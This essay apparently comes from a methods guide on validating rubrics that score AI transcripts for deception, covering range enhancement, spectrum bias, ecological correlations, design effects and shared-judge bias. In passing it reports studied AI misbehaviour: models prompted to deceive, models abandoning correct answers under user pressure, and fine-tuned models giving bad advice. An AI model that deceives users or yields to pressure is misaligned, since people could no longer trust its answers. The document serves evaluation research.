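Psychologists have long picked people from the two ends of a scale and ignored those in the middle. In 1900, Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the practice and simulated its effects. It found that the practice helps a lot in detecting whether a relation exists but gives a misleading estimate of how strong the relation is.

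Extreme conditions increase statistical power, the chance of detecting a relation that exists. If the correlation is 0.20 in the ordinary range, a researcher needs about 194 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With *u* = 3, the correlation in the study is 0.52, and about 27 cases are enough. This reduction could make a study feasible when human experts have to read every transcript to measure the outcome.

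A line fitted to the two ends also has the same expected slope as one fitted to everybody, provided the relation is linear and the researcher selected on the score. Standardized measures such as the correlation do change, because they divide by a spread that the selection has altered. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, says that such figures should not be generalized to the population or used in meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. He thinks the method is perhaps best used for pilot studies.

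Preacher and colleagues also warn that a study without middle scores can't show whether the relation bends there. They accept leaving out those scores only if a researcher has good reason to expect a straight line. Deception rates can only range from 0% to 100%, so a curve is usually the more reasonable expectation.

Preacher and colleagues mainly discuss selecting people, which limits how large *u* can get in practice. If scores follow a bell curve, selecting the top and bottom quarters gives a *u* of about 1.4, which raises a correlation from 0.30 to 0.39. To reach a *u* of 4, a researcher would have to select only the top and bottom one in 10,000. A one-sentence system prompt can produce a *u* that large. Preacher and colleagues briefly consider experiments in which the researcher sets the levels, such as a comparison of no distraction with high distraction. They say that any standardized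 effect applies only to the levels chosen, and they leave the matter to future research.

Three of their recommendations carry over to rubric studies:

- Researchers should not reduce the conditions to "honest" and "deceptive" before the analysis, because this throws away information and power.
- They should not drop mild prompts after collecting the data. Extreme groups gain power only in comparison with a study of the same size that covers the full range, and deleting cases usually loses power.
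- They should say why they used extreme conditions. "To detect a relation with few transcripts" is a good reason, but "to estimate how well the rubric predicts deception" is not.

Researchers can also form extreme groups without prompts. A researcher could run the rubric on 1,000 transcripts from ordinary models, pick the 50 with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and have experts check only those for deception. Since this selects on the score alone, the range formula fits much better than it does for prompts. But some of the extreme scores will be due to chance. When Preacher and colleagues simulated two rounds of scores that correlated at 0.90, only 76% of the cases in the top or bottom quarter in the first round were there again in the second. The researcher should therefore use the original scores, and not rescore only the chosen transcripts and treat the new scores as if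 they had been used for selection.

### Severe patients and healthy volunteers

Medical researchers call a related problem spectrum bias. A new diagnostic test often looks best when its developers compare severely ill patients with healthy volunteers, whom doctors can tell apart without it. Doctors need the test for patients with early or mild disease and for people whose symptoms have some other cause.

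Suppose a test's developers find that it flags 95% of severe cases and 5% of healthy volunteers. The test also flags 50% of early cases and 25% of people with a different illness that causes similar symptoms. Of 1,000 people who visit a clinic with symptoms, 100 have the disease at an early stage and 900 have the other illness. From the developers' figures, a doctor would expect 95 true alarms and 45 false ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be right. The test actually produces 50 true alarms and 225 false ones, so fewer than one in five is right.

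A strongly deceptive prompt is like a severe case in a study of a diagnostic test, and a strongly honest prompt is like a healthy volunteer. Models that sometimes distort the truth slightly under pressure are like early cases. Models that are vague because they are careful, or that say false things because someone asked for fiction, are like people with a different illness.

Spectrum bias can occur without a linear relationship or a numerical outcome, so it also affects rubrics that only classify transcripts as "deceptive" or "not deceptive". The range formula can't correct it. The developers of the medical test would have to try it on early cases and look-alikes, because they can't work out the 50% or the 25% from data on severe cases and healthy people.

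### The same effect in measures of agreement

Wide spread also raises reliability, because a more varied sample has more real variance for the same amount of measurement error. *Direct Selection* gives the relation as

$$\text{reliability}_{study} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{reliability}_{ordinary}}{u^2}$$

A rubric with a reliability of 0.60 among ordinary models would have a reliability of 0.96 in a study with *u* = 3, even if the judge were no better. Preacher and colleagues give the example of a 15-item questionnaire with a reliability of 0.81 in the whole population, 0.88 in the top and bottom quarters combined, and only 0.35 within either quarter alone.

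*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this for AI judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then simulated a judge with that error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the items rank the answers, rose from 0.01 for the most uniform answers to 0.68 for the most varied. In another comparison, a judge with a 20% error rate got a slightly higher coefficient on varied answers (0.46) than a judge with a 10% error rate got on more uniform ones (0.45).

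On the real answers, the coefficient was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. Zhu says this near-match is partly a coincidence, because Haiku's errors came in clusters that happened to raise the coefficient. Even so, the coefficient did not distinguish Haiku from a perfect judge here. Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient with the spread of the scored answers and the value that error-free verdicts would produce.

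Readers should be similarly cautious about Bloom's correlation of 0.86 between its best judge and human labels. Gupta and colleagues took the 40 transcripts from 12 behaviors and a variety of interaction types. That is three or four per behavior, too few to tell whether the judge can rank transcripts that show the same behavior to different degrees. A judge could score well on this mixture just by recognizing which behaviors were blatant and which were absent. If transcripts from ordinary use varied half as much as these 40, the correlation would be roughly 0.64 by the range formula. This estimate is rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations and Bloom's figure is a rank correlation.

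The judge and the human labels agreed most consistently on scores of 1 to 3 and of 7 to 10. Gupta and colleagues care most about agreement at the extremes because they often use a cutoff to decide whether a behavior is present. But with the cutoff at 7, the judge has to distinguish a 6 from a 7. Errors in the middle of the scale hardly matter for a model whose transcripts mostly score 2 or 9, but they could determine the result for one whose transcripts mostly score 5 to 8.

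The opposite problem arises when all the models score alike. Huang and colleagues report a generalizability coefficient of 0.60 for their safety item, much lower than for their other items. This coefficient resembles reliability but separates several sources of error, such as differences between judges and between scenarios. They attribute the low figure to a ceiling effect rather than to disagreement among judges. The leading models in every family averaged at least 9.5 out of 10 on safety, which left almost no differences to measure.

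The explanation is plausible, and the arithmetic supports it. If the variance is 0.3 for real differences between models and 0.2 for errors, the coefficient is 0.3/0.5 = 0.60. Adding some unsafe models could raise the real variance to 1.8 and the coefficient to 1.8/2.0 = 0.90, with the same judges. The study's refuser, the model organism that scored 2.1 on safety, would help to raise the variance in this way. But the item would separate two leading models no better than before, so the higher coefficient would not help someone choosing between them.

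### The dispute over corrections in hiring

One response is to correct every study correlation to the ordinary range. Psychologists who study hiring have made such corrections for decades, and they disagree sharply about the results.

An employer who wants to know whether a test predicts job performance can measure performance only among the people it hired. These hires usually differ less in their test scores than the applicants did, so *u* is below 1 and the correction raises the correlation. An influential 1998 summary put the corrected correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put it at 0.31. By their estimates, cognitive ability no longer stands out as a predictor, and structured interviews rank first at 0.42.

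The dispute is about the value of *u*, not the formula. Researchers could calculate *u* only from studies that had applicants' scores, and they applied the average to all the others. About 80% of the studies had tested current employees, most of whom had been hired by other means. Sackett and colleagues argue that *u* is usually close to 1 in those studies, so the standard correction was far too large. They advise against making any correction without a credible estimate of *u*.

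*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that not knowing *u* is no reason to treat it as 1. It cites average values of *u* of around 0.7 for cognitive tests and 0.9 for personality tests. It proposes estimating the spread among applicants from national norms, reduced by about 10% because the applicants for any one job are more alike than the whole workforce. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) adds that uncorrected figures make predictors hard to compare, because a difference between two tests may only reflect a difference in *u*.

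Sackett's team answered in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that range restriction is small in many settings, so leaving it uncorrected causes only a modest underestimate. Some direct evidence now supports their caution about correcting. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared employees with applicants at two large financial institutions, using samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people. The applicant groups had no range restriction, so their figures needed no correction. The test predicted performance about equally well in both groups, and correcting the employees' figures would probably have overstated its validity for applicants. Results from two companies can't settle the general question, but they show that a standard correction can make an estimate worse.

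Rubric researchers should be at least as careful about *u*, but they can't simply follow the advice to leave the correlation uncorrected. That is the cautious choice in hiring, where an uncorrected correlation is usually too low. In a study with extreme prompts, the uncorrected correlation is usually too high and makes the rubric look better than it is. Guessing *u* is no better, because a researcher could raise the corrected correlation from 0.38 to 0.72 by guessing 2 instead of 5.

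*u* is much easier to measure for rubrics than for hiring tests. Sackett and colleagues suggest giving the test to a group of applicants without using their scores, just to find the spread. For a rubric, we can do the same by running it on ordinary models, without measuring the outcome. With 20 models, the estimated standard deviation will typically be off by about 16%. In the invented study, this gives a *u* of around 3.4 to 4.6 and a corrected correlation of around 0.41 to 0.52, before allowing for uncertainty in the other assumptions.

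The researcher also has to decide which models count as ordinary. Twenty current models from leading developers will probably differ less than a set that includes small and outdated ones, so *u* will be larger. Sackett and colleagues are similarly skeptical of general population norms, because the applicants for one job aren't the whole population. If a company will use the rubric to choose among five leading models, the relevant spread is the one among models like those five.

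### What to report

A rubric study with designed conditions should report the slope in raw units. In the invented study, each additional warning sign went with 8.5 more deceptive answers per 100 transcripts. The standard deviation among released models is 0.8 warning signs, so a typical difference between two of them corresponds to about 7 percentage points of deception, while the residuals are about 13 points. Readers can tell from these numbers, but not from a correlation of 0.90, that the rubric would often rank two released models in the wrong order.

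The design affects the slope less than the correlation, but it can still change it. Oh and colleagues point out that selection leaves the slope unchanged if it acts directly on the score or if the score contains no measurement error. Using prompts to create the conditions meets neither requirement. Errors in the rubric score flatten the slope, especially when the real differences are small. If the rubric's reliability were 0.60 among ordinary models and 0.98 across the six prompts, a slope of 8.5 points in the study would correspond to about 5.2 points among ordinary models. A plot of every condition, with the ordinary range shaded, would show whether the relationship is curved.

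The report should give the slope along with both standard deviations, their ratio *u*, and the models that defined the ordinary range. It can also give the correlation across the designed conditions, labeled as such. The correlation in the ordinary range should be calculated from ordinary models with measured outcomes. If those outcomes haven't been measured, the researcher can give the corrected correlation as a rough estimate, with a range of plausible values for *u* and the assumptions behind the estimate. For the invented study, the abstract might read: "Rubric scores correlated at 0.90 with deception across six system prompts. The standard deviation of these scores was four times that of the scores of 20 released models. We did not measure deception in the released models. If the same line and scatter hold for them, the correlation there would be about 0.46."

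## Why six conditions are six data points

The invented study has 300 transcripts, but its correlation of 0.90 rests on six pairs of averages. The researcher could instead correlate the number of warning signs in each transcript with whether it contains a deceptive answer, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose the number of warning signs has a standard deviation of 2 among transcripts from the same prompt, and this variation is unrelated to deception. The correlation across all 300 transcripts is then only 0.42. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the relationship between averages and the second measures the relationship across individual transcripts. The 300 transcripts are also much weaker evidence than 300 independent cases would be.

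### Correlations between and within conditions

Rubric scores vary partly because conditions have different averages and partly because transcripts from the same condition differ from one another. Let ηx² be the share of the variance in rubric scores that lies between conditions, and ηy² the same share for the outcome. The correlation across all transcripts is then

$$r_{total} = \eta_x \, \eta_y \, r_{between} + \sqrt{(1 - \eta_x^2)(1 - \eta_y^2)} \; r_{within}$$

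The between-condition correlation is the correlation between condition averages, weighted by the number of transcripts per condition if that number varies. To get the within-condition correlation, the researcher subtracts each condition's average scores from the scores of its transcripts and correlates the differences.

Suppose 80% of the variance in both measures lies between conditions, the between-condition correlation is 0.95 and the within-condition correlation is zero. The total correlation is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The rubric can't tell which transcripts from the same prompt are deceptive, but a reader who sees "*r* = 0.76 across 300 transcripts" will probably conclude that it can pick out deceptive transcripts.

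In the invented study, about 68% of the variance in warning signs and 32% of the variance in deception lies between conditions. With no correlation within conditions, a between-condition correlation of 0.90 therefore produces a total correlation of only 0.42. If the within-condition correlation were 0.3, the total would be 0.56.

Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with the higher average score deceives more often, which is a between-group question. The within-condition correlation matters to someone who monitors a single deployed model and can read only the 20 most suspicious transcripts. The total correlation is useful only if real transcripts will come from the same mixture of conditions as the study's. It is also subject to range enhancement, because it depends on how different the researcher made the prompts.

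Sociologists call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used 1930 US census data to show how misleading these correlations can be. The percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who could not read correlated at 0.946 across nine regions, while race and illiteracy correlated at 0.203 across individuals. Across the 48 states, the correlation was 0.773, so coarser grouping raised it.

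The correlation can also change sign. Immigrants were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619). Robinson derived an equation linking the two kinds of correlation, which is the formula above rearranged. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (2019) traces the idea back before Robinson, at least to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939.

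Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual cases because averaging cancels some of the noise, as *Religiosity and teen birth rate in the United States* explains. A single transcript is either deceptive or not, so it is a very noisy measure of a prompt's deception rate. Averaging over 50 transcripts removes most of that noise. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a county-level study of infant mortality, gives an extreme example with made-up numbers, in which two variables correlate at 0.998 across four group averages but at −0.07 across individuals.

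*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticizes the belief that individual-level associations are always closer to the truth. *Mind the level* argues that the level of analysis should match the level of the claim, giving the example that religiosity goes with lower life satisfaction across nations but higher satisfaction across individuals. By that standard, a between-group correlation is the right evidence for choosing among models, but the groups should be different models rather than six prompts for one model.

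### Why 300 transcripts are not 300 observations

Transcripts from the same condition resemble each other, so each additional one tells the researcher less than a transcript from a new condition would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between conditions. If each condition has *m* transcripts, the variance of an overall average is larger than it would be for independent transcripts by a factor called the design effect:

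$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 50 transcripts per condition and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 300 transcripts have an effective sample size of about 12 (300 / 25.5). In the invented study, ρ would be roughly 0.7 for warning signs and 0.35 for deception, so 0.5 is a reasonable middle value.

The effective sample size is 12 rather than six because it counts transcripts that each come from a different condition. When ρ is 0.5, half the variance in such transcripts' scores is chance variation within conditions. Averaging 50 transcripts from one condition removes almost all of that variation, so the average gives about as much information as two single transcripts from two different conditions.

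Collecting more transcripts under the same six prompts barely helps. With 500 per prompt, 3,000 in all, the effective sample size is still 12, and with only five per prompt it is already 10. Spreading the same 300 transcripts over more conditions helps a lot:

| Conditions | Transcripts per condition | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 25.5 | 12 |
| 12 | 25 | 13 | 23 |
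| 30 | 10 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | 100 |

Medical researchers have long had this problem with patients who share a doctor. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. The intraclass correlation was only 0.017, but it reduced the effective sample from 128 to 84 and the trial's power from 80% to 61%. To recover the lost power, the trial would have needed about 80 patients from each of the four doctors, or 10 from each of 16 doctors.

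According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. The correlations in rubric studies with designed conditions will often be higher, because the researcher chose conditions that differ from each other.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a language model on math problems generated from templates. The template accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. On a separate set of problems, the design-effect formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the actual increase was 3.5-fold. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of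 templates, while these tests drew without replacement from a small pool, which made the scores based on many templates especially stable.

The formula above is for an average. For a correlation across transcripts, we can get a rough design effect by replacing ρ with the product of the two measures' intraclass correlations. If both are 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25, and 300 transcripts carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. If all 300 were independent and the true correlation were zero, the probability of a correlation at least as strong as 0.30 would be about one in 10 million. With 23 it is about one in six, and even that is too low when there are only six conditions.

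#### Choosing the unit

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they came from separate things. To prevent it, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three levels. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher independently samples or manipulates, such as the model in a comparison of models, or the prompt condition in a study that varies the prompt for one model. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. Lin advises researchers to choose the unit of analysis before the study and to base the sample size on the number of independent units.

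Fifty runs under prompt D give 50 independent pieces of information about prompt D, but hardly any about a seventh prompt. Each run starts from scratch and does not affect the others, and in the earlier *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin grants that repeated runs may be independent draws from one model's outputs under one prompt. They are still not independent in the way that answers from different people are.

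Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applies this rule to model organisms that researchers had fine-tuned to give bad advice. Nadaf counts each question put to the model, rather than each answer, as one unit, so one set of 2,100 answers counts as 83 units. This supports conclusions about new questions but, as Nadaf also states, not about new models, because every measurement comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

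More transcripts still make the average for each condition more accurate, though in the invented study sampling error already accounts for only about 4% of the variance among the six deception rates. They also improve estimates of the within-condition correlation, which 300 transcripts can measure to within about 0.11 for these six prompts. If a company runs its model under six fixed system prompts and only wants to know about those, it can treat the six as the whole population and reduce its uncertainty by collecting more transcripts.

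The number of conditions tested, however, limits any claim about new conditions. The same limit applies to *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI models with 6,077 questions from 1,080 scientific papers. It reports a correlation of 0.94 between multiple-choice and open-ended scores across 11 models. Resampling the papers shows how much this result depends on the choice of papers, but *OmniVCBench* notes that it does not increase the number of independent model points, "which remains eleven".

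### How much six points can tell us

With so few conditions, even large correlations can arise by chance. For several numbers of conditions, the table gives the smallest correlation that is significant at the two-sided 5% level, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.9, and the smallest *p*-value a rank-based permutation test can produce.

| Conditions | Smallest significant *r* | 95% interval for *r* = 0.9 | Smallest permutation *p* |
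|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.950 | −0.45 to 1.00 | 2/24 = 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 2/120 = 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.811 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 2/720 = 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.707 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 2/40,320 = 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.62 to 0.98 | less than 0.000001 |

The invented study's correlation of 0.90 is significantly different from zero (*p* ≈ 0.015), but hardly anyone would expect a correlation of exactly zero across prompts that range from strongly honest to strongly deceptive. The interval is more useful. It runs from 0.33, which would make the rubric a weak guide even across these extreme prompts, to 0.99, which would make it almost perfect. After the correction for range enhancement with *u* = 4, the estimate for ordinary models is 0.46, with an interval from about 0.09 to 0.86 that doesn't include uncertainty about *u*.

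These intervals assume conditions drawn at random from a bell-shaped population. A researcher who writes six prompts in graded steps doesn't meet that assumption, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

Small studies also exaggerate the correlations they detect. If the true correlation across conditions is 0.5, a study with six conditions will reach significance only about 16% of the time. Significance requires an observed correlation of at least 0.811, so every significant positive result will overstate the true correlation by more than 0.3. A reader who sees only the significant studies will greatly overestimate how valid rubrics are.

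#### Permutation tests

A permutation test doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. The researcher keeps the rubric scores in place, shuffles the six deception rates among the conditions in every possible order, and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. Six rates can be ordered in 720 ways. In the invented study, the rank correlation is 0.89, and 24 of the 720 orders give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, so *p* = 0.033.

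If no two conditions tie, only two orders give a perfect rank correlation, one rising and one falling. With four conditions, the smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 2/24, or about 0.083, so even a rubric that ranks all four perfectly can't reach the 5% level. Tests that use random shuffles have a similar floor. Nadaf points out that a *p*-value of 0.0001 from 10,000 shuffles is the lowest value the test can give, not an estimate.

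*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, includes a test near this limit. The preregistered prediction was that models with more intensive safety training would show a larger gap between their answers to laypeople and to physicians. Across five models, the rank correlation was 0.10 (one-sided *p* = 0.475). The paper gives the cutoff for significance as a correlation above 0.90, although counting the 120 possible orders shows that exactly 0.90 is enough (*p* = 0.042). Preregistering the prediction was good practice, but almost any real relation would fail this test, so the result is weak evidence against the prediction.

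#### A correlation over six models

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) has the same number of units as the invented study. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. In one condition, the user then told the model it was wrong, regardless of its answer. With two further conditions, the study collected 4,800 judgments.

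Jittham wanted to know whether models that already called most reviews genuine had less room to give in to the user. The test correlated the share of reviews each model first called genuine with the share of cases in which it abandoned a correct answer under pressure. The correlation was −0.16 (*p* = 0.77, 95% interval about −0.85 to +0.70). The 4,800 judgments don't narrow that interval, because the correlation has only six points, one per model.

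The main text calls the result "only suggestive support" for the idea. An appendix more accurately calls it inconclusive, since the interval is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. The appendix calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models. It recommends 15 to 20 for future work, but even 20 would give only about 60% power.

Six models can be enough to test whether a prompt changes behavior. Under pressure, all six called more reviews genuine, by 4 to 15 percentage points. If we treat each model as one observation, the average increase is 11.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 15. (Jittham reports an average of 12.8, which doesn't match the six increases in the paper's table.) Each model is compared with itself, so differences between models matter much less. A rubric study can use the same approach to show that a prompt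 raises scores in several models, but this would be a known-groups result, not a correlation with the outcome.

Another safety study shows how a small panel of models can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared how well models recognize harmless records of an AI agent's actions with how little of a harmful task they complete. Across the first seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

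*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) tests 15 models and cites advice to use at least 10 when comparing benchmarks. It reports a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation across 15 models when the true correlation is near zero. The same formula gives about 0.45 for six.

### When one condition produces the correlation

In a hypothetical study with five conditions, four have rubric scores and outcomes of (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3) on some arbitrary scale. These four points form a square, so their correlation is zero. Adding the fifth condition, a very strong deceptive prompt at (9, 9), raises the correlation to 0.97.

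The usual significance test gives this result a *p*-value of 0.006, but the study shows only that one extreme prompt raised both measures. Among the other four conditions, the rubric predicts nothing. Two other statistics are less sensitive to the extreme point. The rank correlation is only 0.56, and a permutation test on the original values gives *p* = 0.17, because shuffling pairs the two nines one time in five.

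The simplest check is to leave out each condition in turn and recalculate. In the square example, leaving out the fifth condition reduces the correlation from 0.97 to zero. The invented study does much better:

| Condition left out | Correlation across the other five |
|---|---|
| A, strongly honest | 0.84 |
| B, honest | 0.90 |
| C, mildly honest | 0.91 |
| D, mildly deceptive | 0.91 |
| E, deceptive | 0.96 |
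| F, strongly deceptive | 0.84 |

No single prompt is responsible for the result. But the range from 0.84 to 0.96 is not a confidence interval. It is narrow because any two of these sets of five share four conditions. Results from a new set of six prompts could differ far more, which is why the confidence interval starts at 0.33.

Leaving out one condition at a time also shows how well the rubric predicts an unseen one. The researcher fits the line to five conditions and uses it to predict the deception rate in the sixth. Without prompt F, the line predicts 63% for it, but the actual rate is 86%. Without prompt E, it predicts 76%, but the actual rate is 46%. Across all six prompts, the typical error is about 18 percentage points. The predictions account for 57% of the variance in deception rates, compared with the 81% implied by *r*². A researcher should report this figure along with the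 correlation, because it better indicates whether the relation holds for a new prompt of the same kind.

The same check shows that the correlation over six models depends heavily on which models are included. Calculated from the figures in Jittham's tables, it is −0.16 with all six models, +0.54 without GPT-4.1, and −0.70 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jittham says that GPT-4.1's extreme position drives the relation. GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, far more than any other model.

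Researchers shouldn't use the check to decide which condition to delete. An extreme condition may be the most informative one in the study, or its prompt may have changed something else. The transcripts can help researchers tell which is true. If the budget allows, adding a few conditions between the extreme one and the rest would show whether the relation holds there.

### Analyses for a small number of conditions

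Researchers have several ways to handle clustered transcripts, and none of them can turn six conditions into a large sample.

The simplest approach is to average the transcript scores in each condition and analyze the averages, which makes the true sample size obvious. Lin notes that when all clusters are the same size, this is mathematically equivalent to using more elaborate multilevel models, and that researchers shouldn't dismiss it as too crude. Its main drawback is that it gives no information about the correlation within conditions.

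A mixed model, also called a multilevel model, analyzes all 300 transcripts while giving each condition its own baseline. For a rubric study, the useful version has one predictor for the average score of the transcript's condition and another for the difference between the transcript's own score and that average. The first estimates the relation between conditions, and the second estimates the relation within them. If the researcher enters only the raw score, the model blends the two relations, and the result is as hard to interpret as the total correlation. The model's weak point is that it has to estimate the variation between conditions from six values. When the clusters are AI models, Lin suggests at least 20 or so for a stable estimate.

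Cluster-robust standard errors widen the margin of error to allow for resemblance within conditions, without modeling it. With few clusters, they don't widen it enough. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters and says that tests with 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. Lin considers fewer than about 20 clusters risky but stresses that no single cutoff works everywhere, and recommends checking the results with corrected versions of these standard errors. With fewer than five independent models, Lin would treat the results as essentially descriptive.

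The cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole conditions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. With six conditions, a typical draw contains only four different ones. Qiu tested bootstrap intervals that should contain the true score 95% of the time. With 10 templates, they contained it 85% of the time. On a test of coding tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with tasks from two software repositories and never with tasks from one, because resampling a single repository can't measure how repositories differ.

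Qiu's remedy is to estimate the intraclass correlation from earlier data and widen the ordinary intervals accordingly. This brought the intervals' success rate back to between 93% and 98% for the simplest accuracy measure, but it failed for a more complicated one. A rubric researcher could do something similar with an earlier study that used many prompts, provided those prompts varied about as much as the new ones.

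A permutation test stays accurate with few conditions, as long as the researcher shuffles whole conditions. Shuffling individual transcripts across prompts would again treat them as independent and make the *p*-values far too small. Even when done correctly, the test only checks whether there is any relation and gives no confidence interval. It also assumes that, if there were no relation, each deception rate would have been equally likely under any condition.

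For a study with six conditions, I would want to see a plot of the six averages, their correlation and its interval, the results of leaving out each condition in turn, and a permutation *p*-value. A mixed model is worth adding to estimate the relation within conditions, where the 300 transcripts are informative. If the mixed model gives a much smaller *p*-value than the six averages do, it has most likely counted transcripts as conditions.

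### Conditions that share a model or a template

Even counting each condition as one independent unit can overstate how much data a study has. Suppose a researcher writes one honest prompt and one deceptive prompt, then rewords each twice. The study has six conditions but only two kinds of prompt. If the rubric and the outcome both separate the two kinds, the six averages will form two clumps, and because two points always lie on a straight line, the correlation will be close to 1. The rewordings usefully show that the result survives a change of phrasing, but they provide little evidence about a third kind of prompt.

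Dependence becomes a problem when some conditions share a feature that others lack. Using the same base model for all six prompts doesn't create this problem, because the model's quirks are the same in every condition and can't make some conditions resemble each other more than the rest. Sharing a model does limit the claim to that model.

For example, a researcher might try to enlarge the study by using the same six prompts with four base models, which gives 24 conditions. If one model gives very short answers, it may show few warning signs and little deception under all six prompts, so its six conditions shift together. Similarly, a confusing prompt may affect all four models. The study therefore has four units for a claim about new models and six for a claim about new prompts. A correlation of 0.41 would be significant with 24 independent conditions, but with four it would have to be 0.95.

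The researcher can still learn a lot from this design by calculating a separate correlation for each model and comparing the four. If they are 0.85, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.88, the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks. If they are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2, the researcher should report that disagreement, not just a pooled figure. Formal tests remain weak with only four models. If the true correlation were zero in every model, all four estimates would still share a sign one time in eight, and it would take six models to bring this below 5%.

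Models from different developers aren't fully independent either, because they learn from overlapping data and some developers train on the outputs of other developers' models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Their patterns of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between families. The paper calculates that the 17 models have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. This suggests that counting each model as a full independent data point is optimistic. It doesn't mean that a correlation across 17 models has only three data points, because the figure applies to combining the models' answers by vote, and part of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for every model.

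When conditions come in groups, the researcher should therefore leave out one whole group at a time. Wang and colleagues did this with the eight organizations behind their 18 models. Their overall correlation was +0.02, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which organization they left out. By contrast, the correlation in *OmniVCBench* stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 whichever model family was left out. In a rubric study, the groups to leave out are prompts made from the same template, organisms fine-tuned from the same base model, and models from the same developer.

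## When one judge scores both the rubric and the behavior

In the invented study, the same judge model marked the 12 warning signs and decided which answers were deceptive. If the judge is biased against curt replies, it may mark more warning signs in a curt transcript and also label an ambiguous answer there as deceptive. Both measures then rise even if the tested model deceived nobody, an effect called shared-judge variance.

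### How much correlation one impression can create

Suppose each score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

$$x = s_x + h + e_x \qquad\qquad y = s_y + h + e_y$$

Here *s* is the signal that the score should measure, *h* is the judge's impression, which is the same in both scores, and *e* is noise. Let *S* be the signal's share of the variance and *M* the impression's share, and suppose these shares are the same for both scores. If the two signals correlate at ρ, the scores correlate at

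$$r = S\rho + M$$

If one impression accounts for 30% of the variance in both the rubric score and the behavior score, the scores correlate at 0.30 even when the quantities they measure are unrelated. If those quantities account for another 50% of the variance in each score and their true correlation is 0.30, the observed correlation is 0.45. With two judges whose impressions were unrelated, it would be 0.15. The observed correlation can also be too low. If the true correlation is 0.90, the observed correlation with a shared judge is 0.75, because noise and the impression together lower the correlation by 0.45 and sharing the impression adds back only 0.30.

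Averaging over transcripts can strengthen the false correlation that the judge's impression creates between the two scores. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each score comes from differences between conditions in the signal, 20% from differences between conditions in the impression, and 60% from unrelated variation between transcripts. Even if the two signals are unrelated, the scores correlate at 0.20 across single transcripts. Averaging 50 transcripts per condition raises the correlation to 0.49, because it removes nearly all the unrelated variation but none of the impression. This occurs when something about the condition triggers the impression, such as a prompt that makes every reply curt. An impression that varied randomly between transcripts would mostly average out.

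Shared-judge variance is unlikely to explain all of the 0.90 correlation in the invented study. If the averages contained no noise and the true correlation were zero, the judge's impression would have to make up 90% of their variance to produce that result. But shared-judge variance could easily exaggerate a strong relation. If the true correlation were 0.80, an impression that made up half the variance would raise the observed correlation to 0.90.

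### Traits and methods

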